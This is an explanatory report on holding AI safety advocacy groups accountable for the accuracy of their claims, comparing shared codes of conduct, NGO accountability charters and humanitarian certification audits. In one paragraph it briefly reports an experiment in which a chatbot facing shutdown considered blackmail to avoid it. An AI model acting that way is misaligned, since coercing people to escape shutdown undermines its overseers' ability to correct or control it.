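# How AI safety advocacy organizations could be held accountable for accuracy

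## AI safety advocacy groups and what it means to hold them to accuracy

AI safety advocacy organizations are nonprofits that campaign or lobby for policies to reduce serious harm from advanced AI. Some also do research, but they are advocates because they try to change what governments, companies and voters do. Much of what they publish is factual claims about what an experiment found, what a company did, or how soon a dangerous system might exist. Holding them accountable for accuracy requires a standard for truthful claims, someone who checks claims against it, a way to decide disputes, and a consequence for errors.

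### Who the groups are

The groups differ greatly in size. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, spent $46.2 million in 2025, according to its *Finances* page. That included $26.7 million in grants to other charities and $5.8 million for media and outreach. In 2024 it spent $17.4 million, according to tax data in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* entry. FLI's largest donor by far is the programmer Vitalik Buterin, whose 2021 gift serves partly as an endowment. FLI takes no money from governments or AI companies.

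PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, operates on a much smaller scale than FLI. Its US branch took in $288,000 and spent $249,000 in 2024, and its five officers and board members were unpaid, according to Lucido Data, a site that compiles nonprofit tax filings. FLI's media budget alone is more than twenty times that. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people when the branch's founder spoke at a San Francisco protest in March 2026. Any accuracy scheme for the sector would have to suit both organizations.

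The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is best known for a one-sentence statement on extinction risk in 2023, which the heads of the leading AI companies signed. Its lobbying arm, the CAIS Action Fund, had revenue of $3.6 million in 2024, and its expenses rose from about $140,000 in 2023 to $2.4 million in 2024, according to Siviq, a site that compiles tax data. Encode AI began as a youth organization and now lobbies on AI bills. The Midas Project describes itself as an AI industry watchdog and refuses contributions from the companies it monitors and from their leaders. OpenAI served subpoenas on both Encode and The Midas Project in 2025, which is relevant to whether scrutiny of advocates can silence them.

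ControlAI, a British nonprofit, wants an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It lobbies many lawmakers with few staff. About three full-time advisers collected 125 signatures from UK parliamentarians in sixteen months, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (2026), the group's only lobbyist in Canada, who writes online as Ishual, reports briefing more than 135 lawmakers since July 2025.

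Besides giving private briefings, the groups sign joint letters, often with allies that have no particular history with AI. In September 2026 the CAIS Action Fund, Encode and FLI joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others in a letter urging the Senate to set binding safety standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026). FLI, ControlAI and PauseAI had earlier endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside labor unions and religious bodies.

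Paid video reaches far more people than letters do. ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while one video it paid an outside creator to make drew 1.6 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. FLI has funded 30 projects of this kind and plans to spend $100,000 a month on them.

Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reported that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on US races in the 2026 cycle. Leading the Future, a political committee that AI executives and investors fund to discourage regulation, had spent $28.4 million by mid-October, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Much of the safety field's longer-standing money comes from philanthropies such as Coefficient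 Giving. The safety side as a whole can therefore no longer claim to be too marginal to check, though some of its members may still be. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, calls the grassroots groups very underfunded.

The people advocacy groups address are often poorly placed to check the groups' claims. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by ControlAI's leaders Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, says that most of the lawmakers they met had never heard anyone explain extinction risk before. A legislator in that position has little to compare the briefing with. Donors are not much better off. Gates's post, a roundup of grassroots groups meant to attract money and volunteers, opens with a warning that the groups wrote most of the entries and that nobody independently verified their claims.

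### Five kinds of claim

How a claim can be checked depends on what sort of claim it is. The simplest sort is a reported fact, such as a number or an event. For example, ControlAI reports on its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, that it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries since November 2024. A checker could mostly verify this with a log of the meetings.

Advocates also describe other people's research. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, told a gathering of video makers about a video on one of Anthropic's experiments, in which a chatbot facing shutdown raised the possibility of using blackmail to prevent it. The video flopped. Spartz then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail buried in Anthropic's paper, and the video went on to get 10 million views. Spartz is a creator, not one of the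 advocacy groups, but the groups now pay for videos too, and a title can make that much difference to how many people watch. To judge the title, a checker would have to read the paper to see what the detail was and how Anthropic had set up the experiment.

Claims about a law or a company's conduct are a separate kind because the evidence is in statutes, company documents and testimony, and the company may hold most of it. The signatories of the Senate letter wrote that AI companies had not been fully transparent about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. One undisclosed incident would be enough to support that claim. The next sentence of the letter makes a stronger claim, that the public and lawmakers alike lack "any meaningful insight" into the models' abilities. Elsewhere, the signatories welcome the companies' voluntary steps toward transparency as progress. Whether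 the two passages are consistent depends on what "meaningful" means.

Forecasts concern events that have not happened, such as ControlAI's statement to visitors that superintelligent AI could arrive before 2030. Miotti and colleagues estimate that their own campaign has roughly a 10% chance of winning an international ban with a budget of $50 million a year, and about a 30% chance with $500 million.

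A value judgment is a claim about what people ought to do or care about. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, the title of an opinion piece by ControlAI's chief executive (Miotti, 2026), is mostly a value judgment. No record or experiment could show that the "must" is false, though someone who thinks the benefits of superintelligence are worth the risk will reject it.

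In practice, these kinds of claims are often mixed together. One passage on ControlAI's home page contains the forecast about 2030, an unqualified assertion about the present state of science ("No method exists to contain or control such a system"), a further forecast that such a system could cause human extinction, and the judgment that everyone must coordinate to prevent it. A checker would have to separate these claims before ruling on any of them. The same is true of a November 2026 statement, organized by CAIS, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company." That description is partly about conduct and partly about how much risk it is acceptable for a company to take.

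Reported facts, descriptions of research, and descriptions of laws or conduct can all be wrong on the day they appear. A forecast can't yet be wrong about its outcome, but it can rest on something that is already wrong, such as a misquoted survey or a trend line drawn from bad data. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch make a version of this point against assigning any probability to AI catastrophe. Anyone can estimate a coin's probability of landing heads by tossing it many times, they argue, whereas surveys about human-level AI collect what they call personal judgments, and in their view the resulting figures have unjustified precision.

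One can accept their description of the numbers and still check them. If a group writes that surveyed scientists put the risk at some percentage, a checker can find out today whether the scientists said so, how many answered and what the question was. It is much harder to establish whether the percentage was a good one. Value judgments, too, usually depend on factual premises, and a scheme could test those premises without taking a side on whether superintelligence should be banned.

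### Four ways of going wrong

People who accuse an advocate of inaccuracy may mean quite different things, and the differences affect what a fair remedy would be.

A statement is false if it conflicts with facts that someone could have established when the statement appeared. If ControlAI had briefed only 250 lawmakers, a claim that it had briefed "more than 400" would be false, whatever the group believed. The remedy is a correction that gives the right number.

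An overclaim goes further than its evidence, even if it may turn out to be true. For example, the headline on ControlAI's home page reads "Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war." The best-known text of this sort is the 2023 CAIS statement, whose signatories asked the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone can agree that both AI and nuclear war deserve priority without thinking the two risks are equally large or equally likely. If the headline rests on the CAIS statement, it therefore claims more than the experts signed. Some of them may well believe the stronger version, and in that case ControlAI could quote them saying it. An organization can usually fix an overclaim by rewording it or producing the missing evidence.

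A misleading omission leaves the audience with the wrong idea even though every sentence is true. The phrase "top experts say" can illustrate this too. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026, without giving a figure, that most AI experts in academia and industry saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole human species. Opinion may have moved since, given the run of incidents with AI agents that summer. But that report and ControlAI's could both be true, and a lawmaker who heard only ControlAI's would misjudge how far the experts agreed. Misleading omission is probably the hardest of the failures to police, because advocates select their facts, as lawyers do, and nobody expects a campaign to print its opponents' case in full. A workable test might be whether the missing fact would change what a reasonable listener concludes about the specific claim.

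An honest forecast that fails is not a breach of accuracy. Suppose ControlAI got its $50 million a year and no ban followed. Its leaders gave themselves a one-in-ten chance, so failure is the outcome they thought most likely. Punishing them for it would teach forecasters to avoid numbers. The claim that superintelligence "could" arrive before 2030 is safer for its author because no outcome can prove it wrong, but it is less informative than a numerical probability. When forecasters publish a forecast, they owe the audience a probability they actually believe and their reasons for it. A group that privately thinks an event is unlikely but publicly calls it near-certain has misled people even if the event then occurs.

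### The four parts of accountability

If somebody doubts the group's claim of 400 briefings, the first thing needed is a standard for what a truthful claim requires. The standard might require substantiation, meaning that before publishing the claim, the group had evidence strong enough to support it as worded. For the briefings, that evidence would be a dated record of each meeting.

Holding a group to accuracy also requires a checker, a person or body who looks at the record. The checker could be a colleague, a hired assessor, a rival group or a journalist. These differ a good deal in how independent they are and what they can see. For example, an outsider can count the names on a public statement but cannot read a private diary.

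Even a diligent checker will run into disputes, so there has to be a way to settle them. ControlAI's own staff count meetings in more than one way. Miotti and colleagues distinguish 18 members of Congress whom the group met in person from more than 90 congressional offices that it briefed. Ishual counts only briefings of at least half an hour. Reasonable people could disagree about whether an hour with a senator's aide counts as briefing a lawmaker, and unless someone has the authority to decide, the group and its critic will go on disagreeing.

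Last, there must be a consequence for inaccurate claims, which can be as mild as a published correction or as serious as expulsion from a coalition or the loss of a grant. Without one, a group can fail to defend a claim and still leave it unchanged.

AI safety advocacy groups do impose consequences on their own people, at least for some things. Transformer reported that CAIS hired the broadcaster John Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted ways with Sherman a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which Sherman told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman later expressed regret for the wording. CAIS acted quickly and explained the decision by citing its values, so it did not have to decide whether anything Sherman had said was true. It enforced a standard of tone, which is easier to apply than a standard of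 evidence but does not replace one.

### Why a clean audit does not settle the matter

A defender might point out that several of these groups already submit to outside scrutiny. FLI has a conflict-of-interest policy, publishes its US tax return and files an entry in the European Union's lobbying register. An independent accounting firm also audits its books each year. The audit has all four parts of accountability: accounting rules supply the standard, the auditor does the checking, the auditor's formal opinion is the decision, and a bad opinion would alarm donors and regulators.

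The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Audited Financial Statements* (2026) describes the auditors' duties, which are about money. They include reporting certain matters of internal control to those who govern the organization and judging whether there is substantial doubt that it can keep operating. The auditors can confirm that FLI properly recorded its $5.8 million of media and outreach spending, but it isn't their job to check whether the advertisements and videos it paid for were accurate, and accountants would be the wrong people to do so.

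Governance rules come somewhat closer to holding groups to accuracy. Future of Life Institute (FLI) staff develop policy positions based on what the organization calls the latest science, and its five-member board makes sure they fit the mission, but a position can fit the mission and still rest on a misread paper. Refusing industry money, as FLI and The Midas Project do, removes one motive for slanting the facts but leaves others, including the wish to win and the sincere belief that the stakes justify a stronger headline.

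ControlAI measures its results by goals it can count, such as how many lawmakers sign its statement or mention extinction risk in public after a briefing, and tells staff to push the numbers up. Its leaders insist that plain honesty is what persuades people, and they may be right. But a signature shows that a briefing persuaded someone, not that the briefing was correct, and a lobbyist whose target is signatures has no separate reason to notice when a persuasive briefing is wrong.

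People disagree about how to hold AI safety advocacy groups to accuracy, and there are five main views. Supporters of shared codes want the groups to write common rules for truthful claims and hold one another to them. Those who favor outside certification want an independent assessor to measure each group against a written standard and publish the result. Supporters of expert review want qualified people who had no hand in a publication to examine its evidence and reasoning, before or after it appears. Those who propose a complaints body would let anyone, including an AI company, bring a disputed statement to a panel that rules on the facts. Defenders of open criticism think public challenge and voluntary correction will catch more errors than any of these institutions, with less danger to people whose alarming opinions might be right.

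## The case for shared codes of conduct

AI safety advocacy groups could adopt a shared code without anyone's permission. They already agree on wording when they sign joint letters to the Senate, so they could also agree on rules for the claims in those letters. A code might commit each group to have evidence for a factual claim before publishing it, to describe an expert statement no more strongly than the wording the experts signed, and to post a correction wherever the error appeared. Each group would report every year on how it had kept these commitments, and the others would read the reports. Under such a code, ControlAI's headline comparing AI with nuclear war would need better support or new wording.

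A shared code of conduct is a form of self-regulation, meaning rules that organizations in a sector set for themselves without any law requiring it. The best reason for AI safety groups to adopt one is that they share a reputation. A senator's aide who catches one group exaggerating will probably discount what the next one says, and may not remember which group exaggerated. Gugerty, Tremblay-Boire and Prakash (2016), in *Regulation by Reputation*, describe this as contamination. Outsiders see little of how nonprofits work, so one organization's misconduct makes them doubt the rest. Their example is Somaly Mam, the Cambodian anti-trafficking campaigner who resigned from her own foundation in 2014 after journalists disputed her account of her past.

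An article in the philanthropy magazine Alliance (2009) gives more practical reasons. Groups that develop standards together split the cost, learn from one another, and can respond together to a government that uses complaints about accountability as a pretext for restrictive laws. People inside a sector also know which of its claims tend to be loosely defined, such as having briefed a lawmaker, while an outside assessor would have to find this out.

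AI safety groups might write themselves easy rules and then ignore them. Relief agencies have had a shared code that they wrote themselves since 1994, so their experience offers evidence on whether this happens.

### From the Red Cross code to the Accountability Charter

In the summer of 1994, eight large relief organizations, including Oxfam, Caritas and the two international Red Cross bodies (the IFRC and the ICRC), agreed on ten principles for disaster work, set out in the IFRC and ICRC's *Code of Conduct for the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement*. Under the tenth, signatories promise that their publicity will portray "an objective image of the disaster situation", showing what survivors can do as well as what they fear, and that it will not take priority over relief. That is close to a rule against misleading omission, since a photograph of a starving child can be genuine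 and still give donors the wrong idea of a country. The ninth principle adds a promise to report openly on what the aid achieved and what limited it, but none of the ten deals with the evidence behind a factual claim.

Only the organizations that sign these codes enforce them. The IFRC's *Briefing Note on Code of Conduct* (2016) describes the code as self-policing and points out that no international association has the authority to punish a relief agency for breaking it. The note exists partly because new staff and volunteers sometimes sign the code without really understanding it.

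Peter Walker, who helped draft the code, told an interviewer for Sphere that the next step was to settle what relief agencies should do, as opposed to how they should behave. Walker and Nicolas Stockton of Oxfam had worked in the 1980s famines in Sudan and Ethiopia, and had seen people die because relief was incompetent. The Sphere Project, which began in 1997, produced a handbook of minimum standards for water, food, shelter and health care. It was never a membership organization, so it could not expel anyone.

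Walker distinguishes standards from indicators, which would be useful to anyone drafting a code on accuracy. The Sphere standard for water is that people get enough and that agencies distribute it fairly. Fifteen liters a day is only a suggested indicator, which field staff should adapt to local conditions. For advocacy groups, the standard might be to have evidence strong enough to support the claim as worded. A dated log of meetings would then be a good indicator for a claim about briefings but useless for one about an experiment. If a code listed only indicators, groups could easily meet it without having adequate evidence. Doctors Without Borders and Groupe URD raised a related objection to Sphere, that standards can turn political and highly varied work into a technical exercise. Walker calls this a really strong argument.

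Sphere has had less to offer on truthful claims. The core standards in Sphere (2011) required agencies to share accurate, up-to-date progress information with the people they were trying to help and with local authorities, which is different from requiring accuracy in a campaign. According to Sphere, the 2018 edition of the handbook incorporated the ten principles of the 1994 code and replaced Sphere's own core standards with the Core Humanitarian Standard. The 2024 edition of that standard requires communications that represent people and communities to be accurate, including in advocacy.

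Advocacy was much more central to the INGO Accountability Charter, a code for international nongovernmental organizations in all fields. Eleven signed it on June 6, 2006, according to its successor, Accountable Now (2026). CRIN's *Accountability Charter for International NGOs* preserves the launch statement, in which Irene Khan, then head of Amnesty International, said that NGOs' growing role in setting the world's agenda gave them a clear responsibility.

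The original *International Non Governmental Organisations' Accountability Charter* (2005) has a section headed "Accuracy of information", in which signatories promised to meet accepted standards of "technical accuracy and honesty" when presenting or interpreting data and studies. Under "Responsible advocacy" they promised clear procedures for adopting policy positions, and under "Public Criticism" they promised that their criticism of people and organizations would be fair comment. They also said they were accountable to the organizations they wanted to influence, among others, which for an AI safety group would include AI companies.

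The Charter's clause on criticism drew attention early. CIPE, a US organization that promotes private enterprise abroad, repeated a review's example of an NGO attacking Nike over something Nike does better than anyone else in its industry. Such an attack might mislead even if every sentence in it were true.

When members revised the text as *The Accountability Charter* (2014), they added a right of reply for those they criticized. Under that rule, the organizers of the November 2026 statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" would have owed Anthropic a chance to answer. The revision also requires members to base their assertions on evidence and on engagement with stakeholders "wherever possible". But it dropped the separate promise about interpreting data and research, which was a real loss. Drew Spartz's video title, which swapped "blackmail" for "murder" based on a detail in an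 Anthropic paper, has some basis in evidence. Whether it interprets the paper honestly is harder to judge, and only the 2005 wording addressed that directly.

A broader framework later replaced the Charter's commitments. Its guidance, *12 Commitments for Dynamic Accountability* (2019), from the Global Standard for CSO (civil society organization) Accountability, tells groups to base advocacy on evidence and on the views of the people affected. The suggested indicators of progress include whether the advocacy draws on local and international evidence and whether the people it targets act on it. The second indicator, like ControlAI's count of lawmakers' signatures, measures persuasion and not accuracy. None of the suggested indicators for advocacy involves comparing a claim with its source.

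### Club theory and the problem of free riders

*Voluntary Regulation of NGOs and Nonprofits* (Gugerty and Prakash, 2010) treats schemes like the Charter as accountability clubs, whose members voluntarily accept common rules in return for a shared reputation. The reasoning behind this, called club theory, is that donors and lawmakers rely on nonprofits without being able to watch them work, so they find careful and careless groups hard to tell apart. A careful group can't set itself apart just by saying it is careful, because a careless group can say the same thing just as easily.

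A careful group can easily join a club with demanding rules because it already does most of what the rules require, while a careless group would have to change its habits. Outsiders can therefore treat membership as a sign of quality. Members gain a reputation that non-members lack, which gives them a reason to pay the fees and do the paperwork.

If the rules are vague or nobody checks compliance, a group can sign, keep writing the same headlines and still display the badge. It free-rides on a reputation that other members earned through restraint. Because groups can now get that reputation without changing what they do, more like it join. Once lawmakers have caught a few of them, the badge loses value for every member, and the honest members have the least reason to stay.

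Monitoring makes it more likely that the club will notice a free rider, and a sanction such as a published finding or expulsion deters free riding. Neither does much without the other, since finding breaches does little to deter them if the club never acts on what it finds. But both make membership more demanding, and Gugerty and colleagues warn that a strict club does not necessarily serve the public better if it attracts too few members. Even a perfect code would leave most of the sector's claims unaffected if only two AI safety groups signed it.

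In practice, many self-regulation schemes don't check whether members comply. Researchers at the One World Trust, a British charity, compiled 343 schemes from around the world. According to Alliance, 51% were codes of conduct, which generally had no mechanism for checking compliance, and 27% were certification schemes, which usually did. International schemes in development and relief were somewhat stricter. *Responding to NGO Development Effectiveness Initiatives* (Lingán, Cavender and colleagues, 2009) looked at 22 of them and found seven that required only a promise, six that relied on self-assessment, six with outside verification and two that depended on complaints. The briefing also mentions that NGOs' overly ambitious claims about their own impact had not helped public trust.

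Gugerty and colleagues examined 224 clubs to find which had strong monitoring and sanctions. Strict clubs were more likely to focus on fundraising, to offer certification and to have existed for a long time. Clubs in the rich countries of the OECD were less likely to be strict than clubs elsewhere, and global clubs were less likely to be strict than national ones. A code for AI safety advocates would resemble the weaker clubs on every count, since it would be new, would concern claims instead of fundraising, would probably offer no certificate, and would draw its members mainly from the United States and Britain. These are only correlations, and the founders of a new club could choose to build in checks from the start, although the usual pattern suggests they would not.

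Organizations may also sign codes because they have come to share a belief that a responsible organization behaves in a certain way, and writing the code helps them work out what that is. *Humanitarianism Governed*, an essay in the journal *Humanity*, takes this view of relief agencies and questions the idea that they were mainly signaling to donors. Most of their codes are unenforceable, and outsiders can hardly tell one from another, so they would be an odd way to send a credible signal. The essay traces the codes to a crisis of legitimacy after the emergencies in the Horn of Africa in the 1980s and in Rwanda in 1994. Aid workers had seen that good intentions could do harm, and veterans among them used standards to redefine the job as a profession answerable to human rights.

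The two explanations lead to different advice. If AI safety groups would join a code chiefly for reputation, the code needs inspectors. If they would join because they care about being right, it needs good discussions among the people who write the briefings and scripts. Inspectors might get in the way of those discussions, since staff speak less freely about mistakes when the minutes could damage the reputation that membership brings. Another risk, according to the essay, is that the people who write a code decide whose way of working counts as proper. Policy staff in Washington might draft a code that treats a street protest group's bluntness as a breach even when its facts are sound.

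### What the Charter's own people thought of it

On paper, the INGO Accountability Charter had all four parts of accountability. Its ten commitments set the standard. Members filed an annual report covering 36 disclosures about the organization and 20 performance indicators, on subjects such as program effectiveness, fundraising and communication, staff, finance and the environment. An Independent Review Panel of accountability experts assessed each report, and members published its feedback. The Charter had a complaints procedure and could expel a member that broke its commitments or failed to report without a good explanation.

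Between August and November 2014, an independent researcher interviewed 26 people involved in the scheme, most of whom spoke anonymously. Sixteen handled the Charter at 11 of the 18 full members at the time. The other ten had helped to run the scheme as board members, panelists or staff.

Thirteen of the 16 interviewees from member organizations admitted that their groups had joined partly to defend themselves. They expected donors, journalists or political opponents to attack their accountability, and they wanted something to point to. An interviewee from Amnesty recalled citing its membership when governments questioned the group's legitimacy. In *Making use of the Charter brand* (2025), Accountable Now, which manages the scheme, tells campaigners that membership helps prove that they hold themselves to account, and tells communications staff that it helps fend off unfounded criticism.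 It may well do so, but members can use it just as easily against well-founded criticism. A group that has misquoted a survey should not be able to answer by pointing out that it signed a code.

Members came to value mostly what they learned from each other. Thirteen of the 16 named this as one of the best things about the Charter, and two found the meetings more useful than the report. Greenpeace helped relief and development groups take their environmental impact seriously, and the panel commended Oxfam for cutting its greenhouse gas emissions by 8.5% between 2010 and 2013. Six interviewees credited the panel's feedback with substantive improvements. One said it had pushed an organization to set up an anonymous whistleblowing system within two years. These examples are encouraging for an AI safety code because AI safety groups also differ in what they know. A group with researchers on its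 staff could teach a campaign group to read a technical paper, much as Greenpeace taught others to measure their carbon emissions.

Almost nobody outside the membership paid attention to the Charter. No major donor made membership a condition of funding, and no interviewee claimed that donors understood the scheme well. Interviewees generally accepted that outsiders rarely opened the reports on the Charter's website. One asked whether a report that four people had read counted as accountability. Someone who had helped run the Charter replied, in effect, that it didn't matter whether anyone read the report, because compiling it forced an organization to improve. Three interviewees from relief and development groups doubted that the feedback had changed much in their own organizations.

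This fits poorly with club theory, which implies that a badge nobody recognizes isn't worth paying for. Yet members kept paying, probably for two reasons. Many talked about the Charter as simply the right thing to do, and some also seem to have treated it as insurance, which is valuable even if you rarely claim on it.

The advocacy groups were the least comfortable members. Clare Doube, Amnesty's director of strategy and evaluation and a member of the Charter's board, said that some of the discussions weren't really relevant to Amnesty. Janet Dalziell of Greenpeace, also on the board, said more bluntly that the agenda came from organizations that, unlike Greenpeace, depend on governments or other very large donors, and that it could distract people from thinking about what accountability ought to be.

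Their complaint reflects the scheme's focus on services. An aid agency can ask the users of a new well whether the water runs, but a campaign group mainly produces arguments, often on behalf of people who cannot be asked, such as future generations. This is even more true of AI safety groups. Under a scheme built around services, they would devote much of their time to beneficiaries, procurement and partners, and very little to whether their arguments were sound.

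The costs also fell unevenly. Annual fees ranged from €1,000 for organizations with incomes below €1 million to €25,000 for those above €1 billion. PauseAI's US branch would have paid the lowest rate, about half a percent of what it spent in 2024. Staff time would have been the bigger burden. Even after the Charter simplified its rules, a full report could run to 40 pages, though members with a good record could file a short one every other year. Seven of the 16 complained about the resources membership required.

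The interviews recorded what people believed about the Charter, and those people had an interest in seeming accountable, though many criticized it freely. Nobody counted the false or exaggerated claims that a group published before and after joining, or compared members with similar groups that stayed out. The panel's job was to judge whether a member had suitable policies and how well its report supported that, not to check a sample of press releases. The Charter may have made its members more accurate, but the interviews can't show it. After years of reporting, Amnesty still faced a dispute over a 2022 press release about Ukraine, which it had to send to outside reviewers.

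### Whether checks make people more trusting

Keating and Thrandardottir, two scholars who study NGOs, argue that codes of conduct may lower public trust, though they are often promised to raise it. The usual case for accountability assumes that donors decide whether to trust an organization by collecting information about it, considering what penalties it would face for misbehaving, and estimating the chance that it will keep its word. Keating and Thrandardottir accept that trust partly works this way, but point out that people also trust those who share their identity or cause, with far less information, and sometimes stop considering the possibility of betrayal.

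Where that sort of trust exists, asking for reports and inspections signals doubt, and supporters who had never thought about being misled begin to worry about it. Keating and Thrandardottir cite social psychology experiments in which outside guarantees made people less trusting, and in which people used to the guarantees stopped cooperating without them. They do not reject accountability measures altogether, but they want anyone designing a code to consider this risk.

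The objection is strongest for a group that runs on volunteers and shared conviction, as PauseAI does, and weaker for a group that lobbies. A legislator hearing about extinction risk for the first time has no bond with the lobbyist for a code to damage, and may well be looking for a reason to believe or disbelieve. Errors can also survive longest among people who share a conviction. A donor who already thinks AI could kill everyone is less likely than others to ask how a group arrived at its estimate of that risk.

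Trust and accuracy are different goals. If a yearly report shows that a group repeatedly overstated what experts had signed, people should trust the group less, at least until it stops. A scheme that kept trust high by not checking groups' claims would fail to hold them accountable for accuracy.

Supporters of codes should be careful about promising that they will raise public trust. Accountable Now writes that trust in NGOs was high when its founders began work in the early 2000s, and that in 2026 trust in civil society is at an all-time low compared with other institutions. Schemes of this kind multiplied in between. There is little sign in that history that codes raise trust across a sector, though the decline doesn't show that they did harm, because there were also scandals over the abuse of people whom aid groups were supposed to protect.

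### What became of the Charter

The Charter's organization renamed itself Accountable Now ten years after the signing. In 2017, it and other accountability networks launched the Global Standard for CSO Accountability, whose 12 commitments replaced the original ten. According to Accountable Now's *The Global Standard for CSO Accountability*, the networks had consulted more than 1,500 organizations. They say that over 45,000 now use the standard, but it is a voluntary reference that each organization adapts to its own circumstances, so using it can mean many things.

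Money was a persistent problem for Accountable Now. A former board member writes in its *Seven Years at the Frontlines of Accountability* that a lack of resources forced the organization to join the network of another nonprofit, Accountability Lab, in 2024. Accountable Now gave up its separate German registration, and Accountability Lab now acts as its legal and financial host. Accountable Now's membership grew by nearly a third that year as more national and regional groups joined, according to its *2024 annual report*.

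Two long-standing members had left Accountable Now, according to the minutes of its September 2025 board meeting (Accountable Now, 2025). The executive director attributed this partly to tight budgets and internal changes, and partly to some organizations having built accountability into their own systems over many years and no longer feeling much need to belong. The minutes are consistent with shared norms having succeeded, but also with the club theory explanation that the badge was no longer worth the fee, and the director's job is to keep members. The board also noted progress in relying less on membership fees, with foundation grants making up part of the difference, which makes the organization less dependent on the groups it reviews but more dependent on funders.

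Accountable Now had seven full-time staff in mid-2026, up from three in 2022, according to its *Launching 20 Reflections From 20 Years*. The Independent Review Panel still gives members feedback, but its role is changing to suit their needs, and members in some tiers no longer have to report. More of Accountable Now's work is now advice, research and bringing organizations together, which the members interviewed in 2014 had liked best. The networks behind the Global Standard plan to update it in 2027 and could then restore the 2005 promise to interpret research honestly.

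## The case for outside certification and ratings

Groups that share a code judge one another, and they have reasons to be lenient because they sign the same letters, apply to the same funders, and may soon want each other's support. Under certification, an outside assessor judges each organization, announces whether it passed, and reassesses it later. A senator's aide with ten minutes to prepare for a meeting could look up the result.

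Relief agencies offer some evidence that outside assessment makes a difference. They can assess themselves against the Core Humanitarian Standard or pay for an independent audit. *Intermediary Report* (2024), a study of the results, found that agencies that assessed themselves generally scored higher than those undergoing their first independent audit. This suggests that auditors examine agencies more closely than agencies examine themselves, but the study did not test the cause, and the self-assessors may simply have been better organizations.

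Scores also rose from one audit to the next. HQAI and CHS Alliance's *Intermediary Impact Study* (2024) treats this as a sign that audits cause improvement. That is plausible, but HQAI performs the audits and CHS Alliance manages the scheme. Scores may also have risen because agencies learned what auditors like to see.

### One audit cycle under the Core Humanitarian Standard

*The Core Humanitarian Standard on Quality and Accountability* sets out nine commitments to people in crises, divided into 50 requirements. The Humanitarian Quality Assurance Initiative (HQAI), a Swiss nonprofit, audits agencies against them. HQAI has used the 2024 edition for all initial and renewal audits since April 2025, according to its *Transition to CHS:2024* (2025).

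An agency that applies tells HQAI how many countries it works in, which helps determine how many places the auditors will visit. According to HQAI's *FAQ*, the agency can submit its humanitarian work alone or add development and advocacy. It then fills in a short self-assessment so that both sides can see the likely weak points in advance.

At least two auditors carry out the initial audit. They read policies, interview staff and partners, and visit a sample of projects to ask local people how the agency treats them. This can take months. The Norwegian Refugee Council (NRC) began its first audit, under the previous edition of the standard, in December 2023 and finished in October 2024.

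The auditors score each requirement from 0 to 4, using a grid in CHS Alliance's *CHS Verification Guide* (2025). A 4 means that the agency meets the requirement in an exemplary way, a 3 that it meets it consistently, and a 2 that it meets it but might stop doing so. A 1 is a failure and leads to a minor corrective action request. A 0 is a failure so serious that it undermines the whole commitment, and it leads to a major corrective action request. The agency has to find the cause, fix the problem throughout the organization and keep records of what it did. If it misses the deadline, HQAI automatically records a major failure.

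An agency that passes gets a certificate for three years and can display HQAI's mark. According to HQAI's *CHS Certification*, the agency then has yearly maintenance audits, mostly remote, that concentrate on earlier failings, and HQAI can suspend or withdraw the certificate after any of them. Before the three years are up, a renewal audit much like the first one starts the cycle again. HQAI publishes a summary of its findings but keeps the full report confidential.

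Agencies have 14 working days to appeal a decision, according to HQAI's *Complaints & Appeals*, and outsiders can report concerns about an agency HQAI audits. HQAI reported that in November 2023 an independent panel upheld an appeal by ACT Alliance, a global network of church-related aid groups.

HQAI has no standard price, and its *Cost estimator* bases quotes on the number of programs an agency runs, their complexity and the risks involved. Most of the expense is auditors' time. HQAI announced price cuts for 2025 averaging 5 to 15% for most agencies and reaching 20% for smaller ones. It planned to achieve them partly by sending smaller teams and simplifying its document reviews. A subsidy fund can pay up to 90% of the cost.

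Agencies may benefit from paying for certification. At the end of 2024, Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office told CHS Alliance members that it would accept certification as part of its checks on the organizations it funds, according to the alliance's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). In 2014, the INGO Accountability Charter could not offer its members a comparable benefit.

### How much of the audit concerns the truth

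Only one of the 50 requirements, 1.5, deals directly with the accuracy of public statements, and it covers how agencies represent people and communities. It applies to a relief agency's photographs of a flooded village, but probably not to a claim about what a minister promised. It would not cover ControlAI's headline comparing AI with nuclear war.

The checks that CHS Alliance suggests for this requirement are mostly about consent and dignity. Auditors look for consent forms, ask whether staff know the rules on images, review leaflets and web pages, and ask people whether they are happy with how the agency has portrayed them. Some of these checks can reveal inaccuracies, since a villager is well placed to notice a wrong caption. But they do not include tracing an appeal's statistics to their source. Under a separate fundraising requirement, auditors come a little closer to checking accuracy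 when they consider whether an agency is realistic with donors about what their money can achieve.

The scoring can also hide a failure on accuracy. A commitment's score is the average of its requirements' scores, but a major failure on any one requirement makes the whole score 0. An agency that scored 1 for requirement 1.5 and 3 for the commitment's other five requirements would average about 2.7 out of 4. It would still have to correct the failure, but someone who saw only the average would not know that its communications had failed.

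The standard exists to protect people who depend on aid, so none of this is a criticism of it. HQAI says its certificate guarantees only that an agency has working mechanisms to prevent and deal with wrongdoing, not that the agency is free of it.

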